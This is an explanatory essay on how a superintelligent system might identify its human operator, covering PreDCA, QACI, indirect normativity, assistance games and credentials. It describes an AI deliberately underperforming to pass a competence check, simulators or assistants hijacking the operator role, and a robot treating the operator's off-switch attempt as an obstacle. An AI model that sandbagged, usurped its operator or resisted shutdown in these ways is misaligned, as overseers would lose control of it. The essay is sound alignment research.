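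No time limit will work if the operator lets the assistant read and answer the system's messages directly. The assistant's loop might then take 0.2 seconds, so any limit long enough for the operator would also admit the assistant. Raising the minimum score would exclude the operator before the assistant. PreDCA's rule that competence should fall within the human range might exclude an assistant that scores 400 bits, but not one that scores 120.

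The length of the loop also depends on where the company's boundary is. The loop takes a day if the company receives information only through letters and reports to managers. But if whatever an employee sees counts as the company's input, the company receives the system's message as soon as the operator reads it. The operator's nod is then also the company's reply, so both loops take one second and a time limit can't distinguish the company from the operator.

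A similar problem could arise inside the operator. Some theories describe a person as several agents with different aims, such as one that wants to finish the report and another that wants to go home. A detector that counted them separately would find several operators in one person. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replies that such agents may cooperate so closely that they behave as one. Kosoy accepts that the framework may need an extension if they don't.

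### What happens after a hypothesis is discarded

Suppose the system assigns 99.9% probability to an ordinary office with a person in the chair, and 0.1% to a strange hypothesis in which the figure in the chair is a puppet and the assistant is the only agent nearby. If the operator and the assistant both qualify in the ordinary office, the system discards the ordinary hypothesis. Only the strange hypothesis then affects its choice of policy, so it serves the assistant.

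If no hypothesis remains, the system has no goal, and every policy gets the same score. A cautious designer would make the system stop in that case, and also whenever it had discarded most of the total probability. The 2023 specification doesn't include the second rule.

Kosoy warns in a footnote that designers must set the score threshold correctly and make sure the room contains no other agents. Otherwise, they risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'". In that film, a scientist tests a teleporter on himself without noticing a fly in the chamber, and the machine merges them. In the office, the score threshold easily excludes the fly, but an AI assistant is much harder to exclude.

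By the end of 2026, an ordinary office has many non-human processes that could be mistaken for the operator. One assistant may be listening on the operator's phone while another completes the operator's sentences. A safety filter may read each of the system's messages before it reaches the screen. The filter's loop is always shorter than the operator's, because the operator can't respond to a message until the filter has passed it. Whether the filter counts as an agent depends on the score threshold.

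The designers could start the system in a bare room, with no phones, network or filter. The assistants could return later, because the specification uses the AI's early history. This looks workable for an AI that begins learning when someone switches it on. But developers train current models for months before customers use them, and automated graders may score millions of answers in that time. If early history includes training, the shortest loop may be with a grader or the training process.

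Kosoy's 2022 suggestion of using information about other AIs would help. Designers could give the system a list of known AI programs to ignore. But they would need to keep the list complete and define its entries loosely enough to cover updated versions, yet strictly enough not to cover a good simulation of the operator.

### The agreement conjecture

A simulator who only watches the office until an important decision isn't in an early causal loop with the system. The operator would then be the only candidate, so the system would keep the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy's defence against this kind of simulator relies on the physicalist agreement conjecture, which is that two physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar prior beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will come to believe similar things.

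A physicalist agent describes the world from no particular viewpoint, while a Cartesian agent describes it from its own. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Simulators have more reason to simulate Alice's viewpoint, so a Cartesian Alice will be more confident than a Cartesian Bob that she is in a simulation. Even if both believe they are simulated, each will imagine simulators who are interested in their own viewpoint.

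Suppose Alice and Bob are physicalists and Alice watches Bob closely. Anyone who wants to simulate what Alice sees has to simulate Bob too. Bob cares which computations are running, not why, so he also expects to experience the simulation made for Alice. They should therefore assign similar probabilities to being in it.

In the office, the system takes Alice's place and the operator takes Bob's. Any simulation that fools the system for long has to contain an operator who reads and answers the system's messages. If the conjecture is true, the system won't adopt a strange belief about simulators unless the operator would find it reasonable on the same evidence. It will also keep serving the operator inside the simulation.

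This fits Kosoy's definition of alignment, under which an AI should pursue its operator's goals according to the operator's own beliefs. An operator choosing an AI could only judge it by what they already believed, so it makes sense to start from those beliefs. The AI can still improve on them by gathering more evidence.

The conjecture may not apply to a human operator, since it is unclear whether people are physicalist agents. A person's prior beliefs may also differ from those the designers give the system. Kosoy expects this difference to matter little when the system can recover from its mistakes, but some mistakes in the real world are irreversible.

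An earlier version of the argument had another possible condition, that the two agents have similar goals. This could make the argument circular, because the system is supposed to get its goal by identifying the operator correctly. The theorem would then guarantee a correct identification only if the system had in fact made one. Kosoy allowed that this might make the theorem a useless tautology, but hoped to get around the problem in a way similar to how Löb's theorem is used in some games between programs.

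### Soto's objections

Soto argued that simulators could interfere with the causal loop. A simulator could slow the simulation, read the system's messages before the simulated operator does, and make tiny changes to what the camera shows. Its loop would then be shorter than the operator's, so a system that chose the nearest agent would choose the simulator.

Kosoy replied that this is why every agent within the threshold counts. If the operator's loop takes one second and the simulator's takes a hundredth of a second, both are within the five-second limit, so the system finds two operators and discards the hypothesis. A simulator that enters the loop therefore removes its own world from consideration. This makes the rule very useful here, although it causes a lot of trouble with office assistants.

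Soto then suggested that a simulator might push the operator outside the threshold while staying inside it itself. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to match what the system would see in the real office, or the evidence will count against it. The simulation therefore has to compute how the system and the operator respond to each other, so it can't make the loop between them much looser.

Soto pointed out that this holds exactly only if the system knows every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could add delays where the system is uncertain, such as inside the operator's brain. Kosoy replied that a small delay wouldn't push the operator past the threshold. If the loop grew from 1 second to 1.3, the operator would still qualify. Excluding them would take a delay of more than four seconds, which the camera would show.

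Kosoy worried more about rough copies of the operator. If a simulated operator were too crude to register as an agent, the simulator could be the only agent in the loop, and the system would select it. Kosoy proposes letting the detector accept rough simulations as operators. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that the copy can't be too crude, because the system must not be able to tell it from the real person. In an office with one camera, though, this may not require much detail. A good language model could imitate a month of typed replies, and simple animation might reproduce the nods.

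Soto's broadest objection was that the system has to search an enormous space of hypotheses, perhaps as large as the space of possible programs for the AI itself. Removing every dangerous hypothesis might therefore be as hard as finding a safe AI. Kosoy compared the problem to cryptography, where a protocol can resist every attack without anyone listing the attacks, as long as its assumptions hold. Soto accepted that a large number of attacks doesn't make defence impossible. The comparison shows that a theorem covering every dangerous hypothesis could exist, but Kosoy doesn't yet have one.

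The theorem would also have to cover how the AI updates its beliefs, because removing bad hypotheses is not enough if the program that weighs them has its own goals. One commenter objected that a practical AI would use shortcuts, and that an unwanted agent could develop in the shortcuts rather than in any hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI should use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges on the correct hypothesis.

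### What has changed since 2023

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes a physicalist agent's goal depend on which computations the world runs and what they output. The original bridge transform always left open the possibility that the world was running every program, which led to the rule that running more computations is never worse. Under that rule, a system whose operator wanted nobody to suffer would have ignored the suffering of a simulated person.

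*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction with a new "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which the physical world settles as few facts about programs as the hypothesis permits. With this transform, an agent can conclude that a program isn't running, which the original transform didn't allow. Goals can now give negative value to a computation, and an agent with several copies no longer has to care only about the copy that is best off.

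The change also matters for the single-operator rule, because finding exactly one operator requires a detector to establish that there isn't a second. A transform that can never rule out a program can't strictly do that.

Several basic results have been proved. The conservative transform always produces a consistent hypothesis about which programs are running, and it can produce every such hypothesis. If a hypothesis implies that the assistant's program runs if and only if the operator's program outputs "yes", then under that hypothesis the world must also be running the operator's program, at least for that decision. A detector needs to be able to draw this kind of causal conclusion.

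The new transform lacks one attractive property of the old one, which is that making a hypothesis more specific only rules out possibilities. Under the new transform, it can also add them. If a hypothesis allows every combination of physical facts and program outputs, the conservative transform turns this total ignorance into a confident claim that physics and computation have no connection at all. A very vague hypothesis might therefore appear to contain no operator, and a system searching for one would discard it.

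*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* identifies the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap. Researchers still have to define regret (how much an agent loses while it learns) for physicalist agents and prove bounds on it. Without those bounds, nobody can say how long a system would take to find its operator or what damage it might do in the meantime. The agreement conjecture is informal, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argues for it but does not prove it.

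In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) report an advantage for agents that plan for the worst case. Their result supports the general approach to uncertainty, but it doesn't test whether an agent can find its operator.

Physicalist superimitation is now called computational superimitation, or COSI, and Kosoy has renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "formal computational realism". COSI was still an informal model in 2023, and Kosoy planned to develop it mainly after the underlying theory of agents was more mature. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, an undated funding request, Kosoy calls it "one candidate approach" and lists a team of two, Kosoy and Alex Appel. The request was for money to hire a third researcher and raised nothing.

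## Picking out the operator by data, human traits or credentials

A test that identifies the operator by causal position can fail in an office where an assistant answers the system's messages before the operator can read them. Designers could instead make the operator recognisable in advance, for example by leaving a unique file on the operator's computer or giving the operator a secret key.

### A file as a landmark

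Tamsin Leake worried that Kosoy's criteria might select "a nearby fly or the process of evolution" instead of the user. Leake, in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, proposes searching the world for a file instead of an agent. QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. In the office, it would work like this:

1. Before anyone launches the system, a computer fills a "question" file with several gigabytes of random data.
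2. The operator opens the file and has about a week to respond.
3. If the file contains a readable question, the operator saves an answer.
4. After launch, the system works out what the answer would have been if the file had contained a particular question, such as a request for a good way of scoring actions.

The operator sees only gibberish in the real week, but in the hypothetical week the operator sees the question and works on it. The answer is a formula that rates the system's possible actions, and the system looks for an action with a high rating. If a week is too short, the operator can write notes that become the question for another hypothetical week. The operator can also ask for many such weeks in parallel, so that the plan still works if one of the hypothetical operators has an accident. The system doesn't write the questions, so it can't choose one that manipulates the operator.

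Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define what it means to find a file. If w is the state of the world and b is the file, a way of finding the file is a pair of programs, f and g:

f(w) = (b, τ)

g(b′, τ) = w′

The first program, f, separates the world into the file and τ, which is everything else. The second combines τ with a different file of the same length, b′, to produce an altered world, w′. The pair works only if f finds b′ in w′. Short, fast programs get more weight, and so do pairs whose altered worlds share more of their past with the real one.

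The file is long and random so that programs have to locate it in the world rather than generate it themselves. A program could contain a copy of the file, but one gigabyte is 8 billion bits, so that program would have a weight of about 2^−8,000,000,000. Directions to the operator's disk might take only 1,000 bits. The digits of pi would be a poor choice because a short program can compute them without reading anything from the world.

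None of this requires a competence score. Evolution and the stock market are excluded because they don't save answers to files, and a company that scores 50,000 bits has no advantage over an operator who scores 100. The operator can also state their goals, so the system doesn't have to infer them from tired or clumsy behaviour. But the operator must be able to write a good formula, or at least make progress on one each week. One commenter objected that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent for the plan to work at all.

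### Who writes the answer

The file identifies a place and a time, and the answer is whatever would appear there afterwards. If the operator would give a hard question to the assistant on the laptop, the system will adopt the assistant's answer. Leake's list of open problems includes a worse possibility, that someone launches a hostile superintelligence during the hypothetical week. Designers could put the operator in a room without a network, but the operator would then have less help with a very difficult question.

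Another danger is that years later another AI could read the file from the old disk, make enormous copies of it, and place beside each one an answer that suits its own goals. Leake and Persson have two defences. First, every answer must carry a signature that the system and its search programs lack the computing power to produce, so a convenient string of bits can't pass as an answer. Second, for each pair of programs f and g, the search uses only the match closest in time, so it picks the original over a later copy in the same format.

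The second defence compares matches only for the same pair of programs. A forger who wrote the file in a different format, such as a mile-long row of magnets, would need a different pair, which might be simpler. If the original takes 1,000 bits to find and the copy takes 980, the copy gets about a million times the weight. The search also requires the question to come between two other landmarks, which might include a copy of Wikipedia and the system's own code. But a forger with enough resources could presumably copy those too, in the right order.

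A simulator who reproduces the office bit for bit also reproduces the file, and can then decide what the hypothetical operator answers. Leake hopes the real answers will outweigh noise from accidental matches in random places, but considers deliberate forgeries by alien superintelligences or AIs on Earth a harder problem. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a random process occurs in some branch of the universe. Leake doesn't know whether this would let aliens forge any file people could make. One partial remedy is to combine the competing answers with a bargaining rule that makes threats less effective.

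QACI rules out desks, markets and evolution as the operator more cleanly than any competence score does. It is weakest against other agents that know about the file and want the system to choose them.

### Describing one person's mind

Designers could also describe the operator's mind in so much detail that nothing else fits the description. Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for defining a goal as whatever a given procedure would arrive at. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a version in which the value of a world is how good a person would judge it to be after ideal reflection.

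Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise. The proposal is to record what goes into one person's brain and what comes out, then find the simplest model that fits the record. The AI tries to maximize the number that this model would eventually produce in a favourable environment, with a computer to help. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences.

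Christiano argued that the apparent fragility of minds helps rule out wrong models, because a slightly wrong model of a mind soon makes predictions that conflict with the record. He was replying to the concern that such a model might be useless. His argument is good for models that are wrong everywhere, but less convincing for a model that goes wrong only in situations the record doesn't cover, such as a long period of ideal reflection.

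A detailed record of one person's brain would rule out a company or a market, but the simplest model that fits the record might not be of that person alone. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the universe has a short description, the best description of someone's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding that person in it, like one of the programs on Xu's list. That model would include the boss, the assistant and the noisy builders, so someone would have to separate the operator from everything else before moving them to a quiet room to think.

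Christiano also warned that someone with far greater resources could simulate the person, control what they experience, and so influence the record. A brain model excludes rivals that don't resemble the operator, but a simulation can resemble the operator perfectly.

### A range for human competence

Kosoy's PreDCA used a much looser description that would fit any human, so it needed no record of a particular person. It combined a very rough model of human cognition, based on neuroscience, with limits on competence and computing power. Soto doubted that the rough model would help much, since simulators could create agents arbitrarily similar to humans and only a very precise model would exclude them. The model could also test only how a mind computes, not what it is made of. Kosoy later said that such a model was no longer necessary, because the causal loop and the agreement conjecture should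 serve the same purpose.

The limit on competence seems to work in the office from the last section. If a candidate must score between 50 and 200 bits, the maximum excludes the company (50,000 bits), the new system (10,000), human evolution (1,000), the assistant (400) and the stock market (250). The minimum excludes the fly, so only the operator remains.

However, most of those scores depend on how long the detector watches. After one week instead of four, the assistant might score about 100 bits and qualify. After a year, the operator might score too high to qualify.

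A company can also fall within the range by performing badly. Suppose it makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions in a year and gets 55% of them right. A random policy would do as well about once in 2^77 attempts, so g is 77 bits. Subtracting 12 bits for the goal "increase profit" leaves 65. An upper limit would therefore exclude well-run companies and keep some mediocre ones, which is not what the designers want.

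Limiting computing power rules out companies only if the boundary drawn around a company includes its employees' brains. If the boundary includes just the board's votes and the standing instructions to staff, the company uses less computing power than a person does.

An AI at the human level has a competence score in the human range by definition. Its computing power may not distinguish it from a human either, because a program can do a person's job with more computation than a brain uses, or with less. A more capable AI could score in the human range by making mistakes on purpose. An upper limit on competence is easier to cheat than a lower one, because almost any agent can perform worse than its abilities allow, but none can perform better. A detector that examined the AI's whole program might find the part that stops the deliberate mistakes once the system has chosen the AI as its operator,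 but a detector that looked only at past behaviour would not.

### Assuming who the human is

Much research on AI assistance skips the search for the operator. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a number that only the human knows. This gives the robot a reason to learn what the human wants and the human a reason to teach it.

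In one of their examples, H makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. R then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward for a number of paperclips p and staples q is:

θp + (1 − θ)q

Suppose θ is 0.52, so H slightly prefers paperclips. Two paperclips are worth 1.04 and one of each item is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. If R initially considered every value of θ equally likely, seeing two paperclips would lead it to expect θ to be about 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8. H does better by making one of each, which is worth 0.04 less but leads R to make 50 of each, worth 50.

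The robot can draw these conclusions only because it knows which actions are H's. The definition lists H's possible actions and describes H as "a human or principal", so a company or a program could fill the role without changing the mathematics. In the office, someone might define H's actions as whatever arrives from the operator's laptop. If the assistant fills in every order form with two paperclips by default, the robot will make 90 paperclips for an operator who wanted staples.

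Later work keeps the same assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies the approach to the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build something without knowing in advance what it is. People needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot doesn't know the human's objective at first, but it knows which player is the human. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to conversations with language models and has the user speak first.

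According to *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), assistance games mainly formalise uncertainty about what the human wants. The paper proposes that an assistant also estimate its principal's attention, workload and mood. These estimates would help the assistant serve someone it had already identified.

The assumption affects safety as well as helpfulness. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes a related game about an off switch. A robot that is unsure what the human wants has a reason to leave the switch working, because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the robot should stop. If the robot mistakes the assistant for H, it will defer to the assistant for the same reason, and it may treat the operator's attempt to press the switch as an obstacle.

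A designer could make R uncertain about who H is, perhaps starting with 90% for the operator and 10% for the assistant. But R could update those probabilities only if it had information about how the operator's actions differ from the assistant's, which the detector was meant to supply. It is reasonable to assume H's identity is given in an experiment with one person and one keyboard, but in an ordinary office something has to connect H to a real source of messages.

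### Accounts, signatures and proof of personhood

Commercial AI systems usually make that connection through channels and accounts. A typical chatbot ranks its developer's rules first, then instructions from the business that deploys it, then requests from the user. Text in an email or on a web page ranks lowest, and the developer trains the model to treat it as information rather than instructions. This ranking resolves conflicts between channels but doesn't establish who wrote the text in any of them.

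Digital signatures give stronger evidence of where a message came from. The sender uses a secret number, called a private key, to compute a signature for the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret. The operator can also delegate tasks this way, for example by signing a statement that the assistant may book meeting rooms until Friday. The assistant then attaches the statement to its bookings.

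A personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is human. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are.

These checks exclude evolution, the stock market and the office furniture without requiring any scores, because none of them has an account. The only other candidates left are those that can act through the operator's account.

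| Message to the new system | Does it pass the check? | Whose goal is behind it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator asks for help with a job application | Yes | The operator's |
| The operator pastes in an order from the boss | Yes | The company's |
| The assistant uses the operator's permission to decline a meeting | Yes | The operator's, if the assistant guessed right |
| The colleague types on the operator's unlocked laptop | Yes | The colleague's |
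| The operator writes from a borrowed phone | No | The operator's |

A personhood credential would not correct the errors in the second and fourth rows, because a real person sends both messages. It would not reliably expose the assistant either, because the operator could lend it the credential to save time. Credentials also give no protection against simulators, because checking a signature is arithmetic and gives the same result in a simulated office as in a real one.

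For a system that only carries out instructions, checking credentials may be enough. A bank machine pays out when a customer enters the right number, without any information about the customer's goals. Mistakes matter more in a system that infers the goal behind a message and pursues it for years. If the operator passes on an order from their boss and the system treats it as the operator's own wish, it may go on serving the company long after the operator has left.

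A private key resembles Leake's file in that both are long random numbers that identify a source regardless of how competent it is. The file refers to a past week, before the system could influence anyone, whereas a key works for whoever holds it now. This makes the key easier to use for both the operator and a thief.

### Serving every agent

All these methods assume that the system should serve one person. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, takes a different approach. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best world is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Earlier formal versions treated agents as basic ingredients of the world. Oesterheld starts from cellular automata, such as the Game of Life, where an agent is only a pattern of cells, and uses Bayes' rule to infer what the pattern wants:

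P(U | s) = P(s | U) × P(U) / P(s)

Here s is the pattern and U is a utility function. P(s | U) is high if something that wanted U would probably be like s. A system built on this idea would add up the inferred preferences of all agents and choose the action with the highest total, so it would not need to identify its operator.

There is a good case for doing this. The colleague's comfort matters as much as the operator's, and a system that serves only the operator will protect the colleague only as far as the operator wants it to. Mistakes would also do less damage. If the system wrongly counted a desk as one of 1,000 equal agents, the desk would get a thousandth of the influence, whereas the same mistake in a search for a single operator could give the desk all of it.

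But the rivals would then get a permanent share of the influence. Evolution as a whole might have little influence, because no single goal explains what it does and its many possible goals would partly cancel out. The organisms it produced could still have a great deal. If there are ten million bacteria on the operator's keyboard and each gets a thousandth of a person's weight, together they count for as much as 10,000 people.

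The company would add its own preference for profit to the preferences of its staff and shareholders. Shareholders who wanted profit would then count twice, once as people and once through the company. They could increase their influence further by dividing the company into ten subsidiaries, each with its own board and targets.

AI systems could multiply even faster. A supplier that ran 1,000 copies of its assistant would have 1,000 agents that wanted an empty inbox. If the copies wanted what their customers wanted, people who could afford more assistants would get more influence, as rich people do in a market. The easiest way for the system to raise the total might be to create billions of simple programs that wanted only what they already had. Counting only the agents that existed before the system would remove that incentive, but suppliers could still create agents beforehand.

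It is also unclear how to add the preferences together, because utility functions have no common unit. If every agent's preferences are scaled from 0 to 1, a chess engine counts as much as a person. If agents are weighted in proportion to their competence, a company that scores 50,000 bits counts 500 times as much as an operator who scores 100, and the system again needs the scores that this approach seemed to avoid.

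The system would still have to decide what counts as an agent. niplav (2023) raises this as a general problem for preference utilitarianism, asking where preferences are in the world and which physical structures have them. Oesterheld presents the formalisation as a first step that isn't immediately applicable.

Even setting the office thermostat would be difficult. On a Friday evening, the operator might want the room at 20 degrees, while the company would prefer to turn the heating off at six. Many of the bacteria would multiply faster at 35 degrees, so with the weights above, the system would turn the heating up.
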